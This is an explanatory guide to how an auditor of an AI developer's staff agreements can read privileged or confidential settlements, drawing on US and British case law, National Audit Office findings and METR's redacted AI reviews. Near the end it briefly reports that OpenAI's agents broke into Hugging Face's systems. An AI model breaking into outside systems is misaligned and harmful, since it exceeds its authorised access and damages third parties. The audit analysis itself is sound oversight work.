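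The court held that Dow kept litigation protection for the two documents it had given Deloitte. Voluntary disclosure ends attorney-client privilege because that privilege depends on confidentiality. Litigation protection exists to stop opponents from using each other's preparation, so it survives disclosure to someone who is neither an opponent nor likely to pass the material to one. Deloitte could not be Dow's opponent in the tax dispute, and its professional rules required it to keep client information confidential. The court sent the meeting summary back to the trial judge, who had to read it and decide whether Deloitte could release part of it.

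An auditor of staff agreements may be in a weaker position than Deloitte. An auditor who isn't an accountant may have no equivalent professional duty of confidentiality, so the engagement contract has to impose a firm one. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit found a promise of confidentiality "to the extent possible" too weak. An auditor who works for a regulator, or for a group that represents whistleblowers, might also count as a potential opponent. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost litigation protection for expense reports because it had shown them to the Defense Department's audit agency, its most likely opponent in a dispute over expenses.

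Disclosing a document to an accountant, even in confidence, can waive attorney-client privilege and leave a company with only litigation protection. Faegre Drinker's *The DC Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte* explains that Textron, an industrial company, had waived the privilege through disclosure to its accountants. The First Circuit then held that Textron's tax papers were not prepared because of litigation, so litigation protection did not cover them either.

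The Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025) followed the reasoning in *Deloitte*. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and its board had hired two law firms to investigate its alleged part in a bribery scheme. Shareholders suing the company obtained an order for all the documents it had withheld, and the appeals court cancelled the order. The court held that investigations to obtain legal advice were privileged even though FirstEnergy also used the results for business decisions, such as whom to employ. FirstEnergy had given its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, thousands of documents but withheld privileged ones. Anything it shared from the investigations kept at least its litigation protection.

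The ruling also helps an auditor in two ways. The court accepted that a company can't hide a fact by having a lawyer pass it on, and it held that releasing an investigation's bare conclusions does not waive protection for the lawyers' advice. The shareholders asked the court to clarify what witnesses had to disclose about facts they learned from the lawyers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit Protects Internal Investigation Materials from Disclosure in Civil Suit* (2025). The panel refused, as Law360 reported, and on 21 November 2025 the full court declined to rehear the case (Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025)). The line between a fact and a lawyer's account of it is therefore still open to dispute.

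*Pacific Pictures* shows the risk to a company of relying on a promise of confidentiality. An employee had taken documents from Toberoff's files and sent them to DC Comics, which was in a long dispute with the heirs. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and to subpoena the documents. The prosecutors promised not to give them to anyone outside government unless a law or court order required it. Toberoff handed them over without blacking anything out, and DC Comics then demanded them.

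The Ninth Circuit ruled for DC Comics and rejected selective waiver, the theory that a client can disclose a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. Nine other federal appeals courts had already rejected the theory, and only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it. The prosecutors' letter did not preserve the privilege. The subpoena did not make the disclosure involuntary, because Toberoff had asked for the subpoena and had not claimed privilege. The court amended its opinion in May 2012 without changing these holdings.

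*Pacific Pictures* does not conflict with *Deloitte*, because it concerned attorney-client privilege rather than litigation protection. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit adopted a rule similar to *Deloitte*'s in a tax case about Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer. A Californian developer that shows an auditor a lawyer's memo on a risky clause would therefore probably lose attorney-client privilege for the memo. It may keep litigation protection, but only if its lawyers wrote the memo because of an expected dispute.

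English law more readily allows a company to show a privileged document to someone in confidence for a limited purpose and still withhold it from others. In *British Coal Corporation v Dennis Rye* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that British Coal had not waived privilege in a civil claim by giving documents to the police for a criminal case. The company should agree the purpose and the duty of confidentiality in writing before sharing the document. A developer with a Californian parent and a British subsidiary needs to be especially careful, because an American court might apply its own rules to a document that the subsidiary shared in London.

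### Ways to see more without causing a waiver

The auditor should start with a log of withheld items, which lawyers call a privilege log. Three entries from the hypothetical developer might look like this.

| Item | Date | From and to | Description | Reason for withholding | Did any of the text go to a worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-1 | 5 June 2023 | Outside lawyers to general counsel | Memo on the US-1 agreement | Privilege | No |
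| W-2 | 2 May 2024 | General counsel to outside lawyers | Draft settlement with L-214, with comments | Both protections | Yes, without comments, on 8 May |
| W-3 | 30 September 2025 | Legal team only | Spreadsheet of 22 disputes | Litigation protection | No |

According to the last column, which is the most important, the auditor should ask for the text that L-214 received on 8 May. For W-3, the auditor can ask for the names and dates without the lawyers' opinions.

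Privilege logs in lawsuits are often less informative. Dow's log described the subject of its three documents only as tax issues related to a partnership. In the FirstEnergy case, the two sides had agreed not to log many communications with outside lawyers. An auditor who wants a useful log should specify its columns in the engagement contract.

The best next step is usually to separate the facts from the legal advice, because the company doesn't have to disclose any advice. Redaction (blacking out the protected passages) is quicker when only a few comments contain advice. But the company's lawyers decide what to black out, and they may remove a clause along with the comment on it. The auditor can check for this by comparing the redacted document with a signed copy.

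Companies may also offer a non-waiver agreement, in which both sides agree that showing a document to the auditor does not give up any protection. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, such an agreement binds only the people who made it unless a court includes it in an order, so a former employee suing the company could still claim a waiver. A federal court can protect disclosures connected with a case before it, but a voluntary audit usually has no such case. The company and the auditor also can't rely on a common interest in legal compliance, because the court in *Pacific Pictures* limited the common-interest exception to people pursuing a joint legal strategy.

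If the auditor doubts the log, an independent lawyer can read the withheld items. The company should formally hire this lawyer for legal advice, because showing the documents to a lawyer who acts only for the auditor could waive privilege. The auditor should approve the choice and set the questions in advance, such as whether any withheld file contains a document that the company sent to a worker. The lawyer can then answer yes or no without describing the withheld advice. *FirstEnergy* supports the view that disclosing such bare conclusions does not waive privilege, though it doesn't bind courts in California.

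More ambitiously, the company's lawyers could hire the auditor. If they need the auditor's help to give legal advice, privilege may cover the auditor's work, and the auditor can then see much more. But the findings may become secret too. The company controls the privilege, so it could decide not to publish the report even if the auditor found 40 restrictive agreements.

A company that runs the audit through its lawyers can promise, before the work starts, to publish the findings whatever they are. That helps, but it also weakens the claim to privilege, because the more clearly an audit exists to inform the public, the harder it is to argue that its purpose is to help lawyers advise the company. It makes more sense to keep the main audit outside the lawyers' engagement and use a separate privileged review for the few items that need one. The signed agreements should never go through that review,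 because they aren't privileged.

### What lawyers tell financial auditors

Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for decades, because they need to know about lawsuits that could cost a company money, and the company's lawyers know the most about them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2505*, the company's managers list the pending and threatened claims and ask the lawyers to write to the auditor about them. The lawyers comment on the list, identify any omissions or confirm that it is complete, and give reasons for any limits on their answers. The auditor also reads the company's correspondence with its lawyers and the lawyers' invoices.

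In 1975, the American Bar Association adopted a policy on how lawyers should answer auditors' questions. Under the policy, lawyers can discuss pending lawsuits and claims that someone has openly threatened. They do not have to answer general questions about claims that nobody has made yet. They comment on such a claim only if the client has identified it and asked them to comment. They normally predict an outcome only if a loss is "probable" or "remote", and the policy defines both words narrowly. *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (2020) describes the same limits.

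This compromise gives the auditor less than full access. But under the standard, the auditor can't give an unqualified opinion if a lawyer refuses to provide the requested information. Information from the company's own lawyers can't replace what an outside lawyer refuses to provide.

An auditor of staff agreements could use much the same procedure. The hypothetical developer would list every agreement with a current or former worker that each outside law firm had negotiated, drafted or stored since December 2021, and ask the firm three questions:

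- Is the list complete, and if not, what is missing?
- Does the firm hold any version of a template that is not in the version register?
- Has the firm limited its answers, and if so, why?

The developer can answer all of these questions without disclosing legal advice. If it had left the 30 separation agreements off its list, an honest answer to the first question would reveal them.

The financial procedure would need some changes for this audit. It lets lawyers leave out claims too small to affect the company's accounts, but a $20,000 settlement could contain the worst restriction in the files, so the auditor should set no minimum amount. The questions should also cover agreements that ended a dispute before anyone threatened to sue, which a letter about litigation might omit. A cautious law firm may be reluctant to answer the auditor's questions because the bar association's policy was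 written for questions about financial losses. The company can reduce that risk by agreeing on the questions with its law firms before the audit begins.

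## Confidential settlements and the reporting of gaps

Even if a law firm confirms that the hypothetical developer has 15 settlements with former staff, the developer may refuse to show them because they are confidential. This usually means that the company, the former employee or both promised to keep the agreement secret. That promise is a contract term, so the people who made it can cancel it, and unlike privilege, it seldom defeats a subpoena.

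The auditor should therefore ask to see the secrecy clause before accepting the refusal, because the clause reveals almost nothing about the dispute once the name and the amount are blacked out.

### Whom the clause binds and what it covers

A secrecy clause can cover an agreement's existence, the amount of money, the other terms or the facts of the dispute. The table compares paragraph 10 of the release that OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024 with three British government clauses. The British clauses come from *Confidentiality clauses and special severance payments* (2013), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments.

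| Clause | Who promises secrecy | What is secret | Permitted disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 release | Worker | Terms and amount | The worker's lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children; anyone else if the law requires it |
| Government lawyers' standard clause | Worker | Existence, negotiation and terms | Professional advisers and immediate family; anyone else if the law requires it |
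| Government lawyers' clause for settlements reached through ACAS, the public conciliation service | Both sides | Terms | Worker: much the same; employer: when management purposes or the law require it |
| Ministry of Defence settlement of a sex discrimination claim | Worker | The events that led to the claim | Lawyers, other advisers and spouse; anyone else if the law requires it |

Paragraph 10 places no obligation on OpenAI, so the company could give an auditor a signed copy without breaching it, though data protection law might limit what it showed. An employer that used the ACAS clause would have to decide whether an audit served "management purposes". An audit that its board had ordered might qualify, but a request from a campaign group probably would not.

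An auditor who approaches the former employee is in a much weaker position. The accountant listed in paragraph 10 is the worker's own, not one auditing the company. The worker could show the release to a lawyer for advice, but if the lawyer then described the terms to the auditor, the worker would be liable for the breach. Someone with 3,000 vested units could therefore have lost them, and owed OpenAI's legal costs, by showing an auditor the document.

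Under paragraph 14, the worker also had to notify OpenAI promptly in writing of any court or agency order that required disclosure. The company could therefore learn that someone was about to hand over documents.

Paragraph 10 does not list the agreement's existence among the things that must be kept secret, but the journalist who revealed the terms reported that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. She may have seen a different version, or read the ban on indirect disclosure more broadly. A former employee who is unsure whether they may mention the agreement will probably say nothing without the company's written permission.

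The former employee may not have a copy either. The Committee of Public Accounts' *Confidentiality Clauses and Special Severance Payments* (2014), a British parliamentary report, describes a doctor who had warned managers about understaffing and poor record keeping. The doctor's employer, a local health body, offered the doctor £80,000 to leave, and later £120,000. The draft agreement required the doctor to return all documentation. The doctor refused to sign and eventually got the job back, after four years away on full pay.

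### How far the law helps an auditor

Several laws limit secrecy clauses, but most protect reports to public authorities or discussion of particular kinds of wrongdoing. They seldom entitle someone to give a settlement to a private auditor.

Under US federal law, SEC Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC, but not with an auditor the company has hired. The Speak Out Act of 2022 restricts secrecy agreements about sexual harassment and assault, but only those made before the dispute arose, so it doesn't affect confidentiality terms in a later settlement.

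Under section 1001 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the settlement of a filed claim can't bar the claimant from disclosing the facts of workplace harassment or discrimination, though the two sides can keep the amount secret. Section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code protects the right of employees who sign separation agreements to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. A former employee could rely on these laws to tell an auditor about such conduct. The laws don't cover a dangerous model test that broke no law, and neither clearly allows the person to hand over the agreement itself.

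In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, meaning whistleblowing that meets certain legal conditions. A disclosure to the employer can qualify, and the Act treats a disclosure to an outsider as one to the employer if it follows a procedure the employer has authorised. The developer could therefore help L-214 report a danger to the auditor by naming the auditor in its British whistleblowing procedure. But giving the auditor a copy of L-214's settlement would qualify only if the copy tended to show wrongdoing of a kind listed in the Act.

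In Britain, the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 lets victims of crime speak to certain people, such as the police and lawyers, despite a secrecy clause. The Employment Rights Act 2025 contains a wider provision on harassment and discrimination, which applies only once ministers bring it into force. Neither Act gives an auditor a general right to read settlements, so in all three places the auditor mostly depends on permission.

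### Six ways to learn about a closed settlement

Suppose that confidentiality binds only the former employee in six of the developer's 15 settlements and both sides in the other nine. The six contracts let the developer show them to the auditor without anyone's consent. For the other nine, the developer writes to the former employees, consents to the disclosure itself and asks them to tell the auditor directly whether they agree. Four agree, two refuse and three, including L-214, don't answer. The auditor can now read ten of the settlements but not the other five.

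| Route | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The full terms for everyone who agrees | The terms for those who refuse or don't reply |
| Redacted text | The wording of the visible clauses | Whether a hidden passage adds a condition |
| Supervised reading | The full terms | Whether the auditor read them correctly, since nobody else can check |
| Neutral lawyer's summary | Answers to the auditor's questions | Problems that nobody asked about |
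| Count matched to payments | Roughly how many settlements exist | What they contain, or whether some involved no money |
| Audit exception in new settlements | The terms of future settlements | Anything about the existing ones |

Consent gives the auditor the best evidence, but people with the harshest terms may be the most afraid to give it. In its letter, the company should promise not to penalise anyone who consents. The auditor should not tell the company who refused, though the company may be able to work that out from which agreements the auditor asks to see.

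Redaction works well if only the amount or the facts of the dispute are secret. It is less useful if both sides promised to keep all the terms secret, because the auditor needs to read the terms. The company should black out only names, figures and descriptions of the dispute. If it blacks out the whole payment clause, it may hide a condition that the person forfeits the money if they speak to a regulator.

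Supervised reading reduces the risk of a leak, but it is still a disclosure and may need consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that only part of the audit team see sensitive material at AI companies, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Two members of the team could read each settlement separately and compare notes.

A neutral lawyer may be able to read the five closed settlements if the secrecy clauses allow disclosure to the company's professional advisers. The lawyer could then tell the auditor how many of the five restrict reports to regulators. A total of five would reveal that all of these people had signed such a restriction, so the company should check that the clauses allow the lawyer to report a total.

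Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor can test either method on the ten open settlements. If the lawyer or the software misses a restriction the auditor has already found, the auditor has good reason to doubt the answers about the other five.

The auditor checks the count against accounts payable and payroll. Suppose these records show 17 payments to former staff or their lawyers that look like settlement money. Three are instalments to one person, so there are 15 recipients, which matches the legal team's list. This supports the count, but the check doesn't cover the settlements' terms or detect any settlement that involved no money.

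The last route takes little effort, because the company only has to add a sentence to its settlement template. The sentence could read, "Either side may show this agreement to an independent auditor of the company's staff agreements who promises to keep names confidential." British hospital trusts began to do something similar in 2013, when they had to confirm that the National Audit Office and Parliament could still scrutinize their severance deals.

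### What the National Audit Office asked for in 2013

In June 2013 the National Audit Office suggested that the Treasury ask other public bodies for the same confirmation that hospital trusts already had to give. The suggestion came from an investigation that relied heavily on payment records. The office's head has statutory authority to examine how departments use public money, so the office had more power than most auditors of an AI developer would have. The office chose five departments by judgment, drawing on its earlier audits, letters from the public and press coverage.

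The culture department asked not to take part, and it had not settled the matter with the auditors by the time the fieldwork ended. Lawyers at some other departments questioned the auditors' right of access, which caused delays.

None of the remaining four departments could say how many compromise agreements (as settlement agreements were then called in Britain) they and their related bodies had signed. The auditors therefore looked for special severance payments, which go beyond what a leaver's contract or the law requires. The Treasury generally had to approve these in advance, but it had no central list of approvals. It gave the auditors about 5,000 emails, and they had to open each one.

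The auditors estimated from the emails that the Treasury had approved 1,053 payments worth £28.4 million in the three years to March 2013, with a median of £15,000. These figures cover approvals rather than actual payments. In 41 cases where the auditors knew the final sum, it averaged 89% of the approved amount. Some bodies had paid without asking, and the Treasury had not approved settlements reached through judicial mediation. Some Treasury teams also never shared their separate files.

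The auditors requested 72 agreements and read 50.

| Departmental group | Requested | Supplied by departments | Read | Confirmed not to exist | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and local government | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Education | 18 | 17 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Health | 23 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Defence | 21 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 72 | 44 | 50 | 4 | 18 |

The last two columns are based on the notes for each department. Elsewhere the report lists five agreements as confirmed not to exist, which would leave 17 unread. Either way, about a quarter of what the auditors had asked for went unread.

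The review covered more agreements than the departments supplied because it included six others found in the Treasury's files. In health, the ten unread cases came from hospital and local health trusts whose agreements the department did not hold. The Ministry of Defence supplied four more agreements after time had run out.

Of the 50 agreements, 49 required their existence and terms to be kept secret. Twenty-three barred the former employee from making disparaging statements, and 12 had a matching promise by the employer. The National Audit Office concluded that none could prevent legally protected whistleblowing, but only six, all in the health sector, said so. Some people it interviewed had felt gagged anyway. The auditors warned that the results did not describe special severance payments in general, because they had chosen the cases by judgment.

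The National Audit Office's *Confidentiality clauses and special severance payments follow up* extended the first investigation later in 2013. It covered the culture, defence and health departments, including the one that had stayed out of the earlier work. Agbonlahor's *NAO wants severance rules* (2013) reports that the follow-up found the Treasury had approved some payments to people whose conduct had breached the Civil Service Code.

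The Committee of Public Accounts drew on both investigations. It reported that 88% of the agreements in the sample had a confidentiality clause and that two had terms that might count as gagging clauses. The first investigation had found confidentiality clauses in 98%, so the committee's figures probably come from the second.

The committee also found that public bodies normally had to disclose special severance payments in their annual accounts, but could leave out details if publishing them would break a secrecy clause. An employer could therefore avoid disclosing those details by first promising secrecy. The committee wanted such omissions to be exceptional and to need the Treasury's approval.

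At first the Treasury saw no need to collect central data on payments totalling less than £10 million a year. After a hearing in July 2013, it accepted that more oversight was necessary. Under the Cabinet Office's *Settlement Agreements* (2019), civil service employers must not use a settlement to stop someone from speaking out or to cover up a failure. The *Guidance on Public Sector Exit Payments* (2022) tells public bodies to document the process they follow for special severance payments. An auditor in the public sector today should start with more records than the 2013 team did.

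### Reporting what the auditor could not read

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, a scope limitation may result from a company's refusal, from the nature or timing of the work, or from events outside the company's control, such as a fire. If the auditor can get the same evidence another way, there is no limitation. If the limitation is material, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or, where the law allows, withdraw.

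Readers can judge the gap for themselves if the auditor publishes a coverage table. The table below covers the 150 leavers' files that the auditor set out to read at the hypothetical developer.

| Group | Expected | Read in full | Withheld | Missing or incomplete | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignations | 40 | 37 | 0 | 3 | The company deleted two files after four years and can't find the third |
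| Layoffs | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Dismissals | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Negotiated senior exits | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | An email mentions a side letter that nobody can find |
| Settlements | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Both sides promised secrecy; two people refused consent and three did not reply |
| Total | 150 | 141 | 5 | 4 | |

The expected numbers must come from the departure list that the auditor has tested, not from the files the company produced. Otherwise a company could supply ten of its fifteen settlements and appear to have supplied them all. "Withheld" means that the company has the document but won't or can't show it. "Missing" means that nobody has found it. A partly redacted agreement belongs under "withheld", with a note of what the auditor could read.

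If the auditor finds a restriction on reporting safety concerns in two of the ten open settlements, the total for all 15 could be anywhere from two, if none of the five closed settlements contains such a restriction, to seven, if all five do. The share is therefore between 13% and 47%.

The auditor did not choose the ten open agreements at random, so finding a restriction in two of them does not justify assuming that one of the other five has one. The ten are open because of the wording of their secrecy clauses or because the people involved agreed, and both could be connected with how restrictive the rest of the agreement is.

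The auditor can still report that at least two settlements contain a restriction, because nothing in the closed settlements could change that. The closed settlements also don't affect the findings from the 30 layoff files. But if all ten open settlements had been free of restrictions, the auditor could not have reported that all 15 were.

The company may offer a signed statement about the five closed settlements, which auditors call a written representation. A useful statement would be specific. For example, the general counsel could confirm that the company has 15 settlements from the period, that she has read these five, and that each of them allows the person to report a safety concern to any public authority.

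To sign honestly, she would have to read the agreements, and she couldn't later claim to have misunderstood what the auditor had asked. But the auditor still couldn't check her statement, so the report should keep the range of two to seven and include her statement beside it. The National Audit Office had the same difficulty in 2013. Some hospital trusts told the Treasury that a proposed settlement would not prevent whistleblowing, and the auditors could not verify whether this was true of the final agreements.

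The company could also promise the five people in writing that it will not enforce any restriction on reporting safety concerns. That might help them more than a statement to the auditor would, but it wouldn't reveal what they had signed.

### Access for auditors of AI companies in 2026

Outside reviewers of AI models have had similar disputes with companies about what they can read and publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to confidential information, including governance records and staff interviews. They propose four levels of assurance, with auditors relying more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and able to rule out significant deception at the highest. The first level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

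The proposal is mainly about the safety and security of AI systems, but its levels suit staff agreements too. An auditor who accepted the general counsel's statement about the five settlements would be relying on the company, as the lower levels allow. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a redacted report if the board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full one. At the hypothetical developer, the board could see which departures the closed settlements concerned, while the public would see only the totals.

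Actual access has often been narrower. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes these terms and asks whether auditors can make up for limited access with other resources.

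Their experiments suggest that the value of access to a model's internal workings depends on the task. More queries and computing power helped more than this access when the auditor wanted to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, but the access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. An auditor of staff agreements has little that can substitute for access to confidential settlements, because reading another 100 resignation files would not narrow the range for the settlements at all.

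*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the clearest recent example of how to report a gap. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

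The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR read a private version of Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The redaction terms therefore did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public.

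Earlier in the year, METR had also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. That statement lets readers tell a minor redaction from one that removed key evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, listed the private evidence METR had received, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

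These statements prevent a company from making a partial review look complete, but readers still can't check the hidden evidence and must trust METR's judgment about what mattered. An auditor of staff agreements should secure the same rights in the engagement contract, along with the right to publish the coverage table. Anthropic could argue that details of its research would help competitors, but that argument would hardly apply to the number of settlements a developer's auditor could not read.
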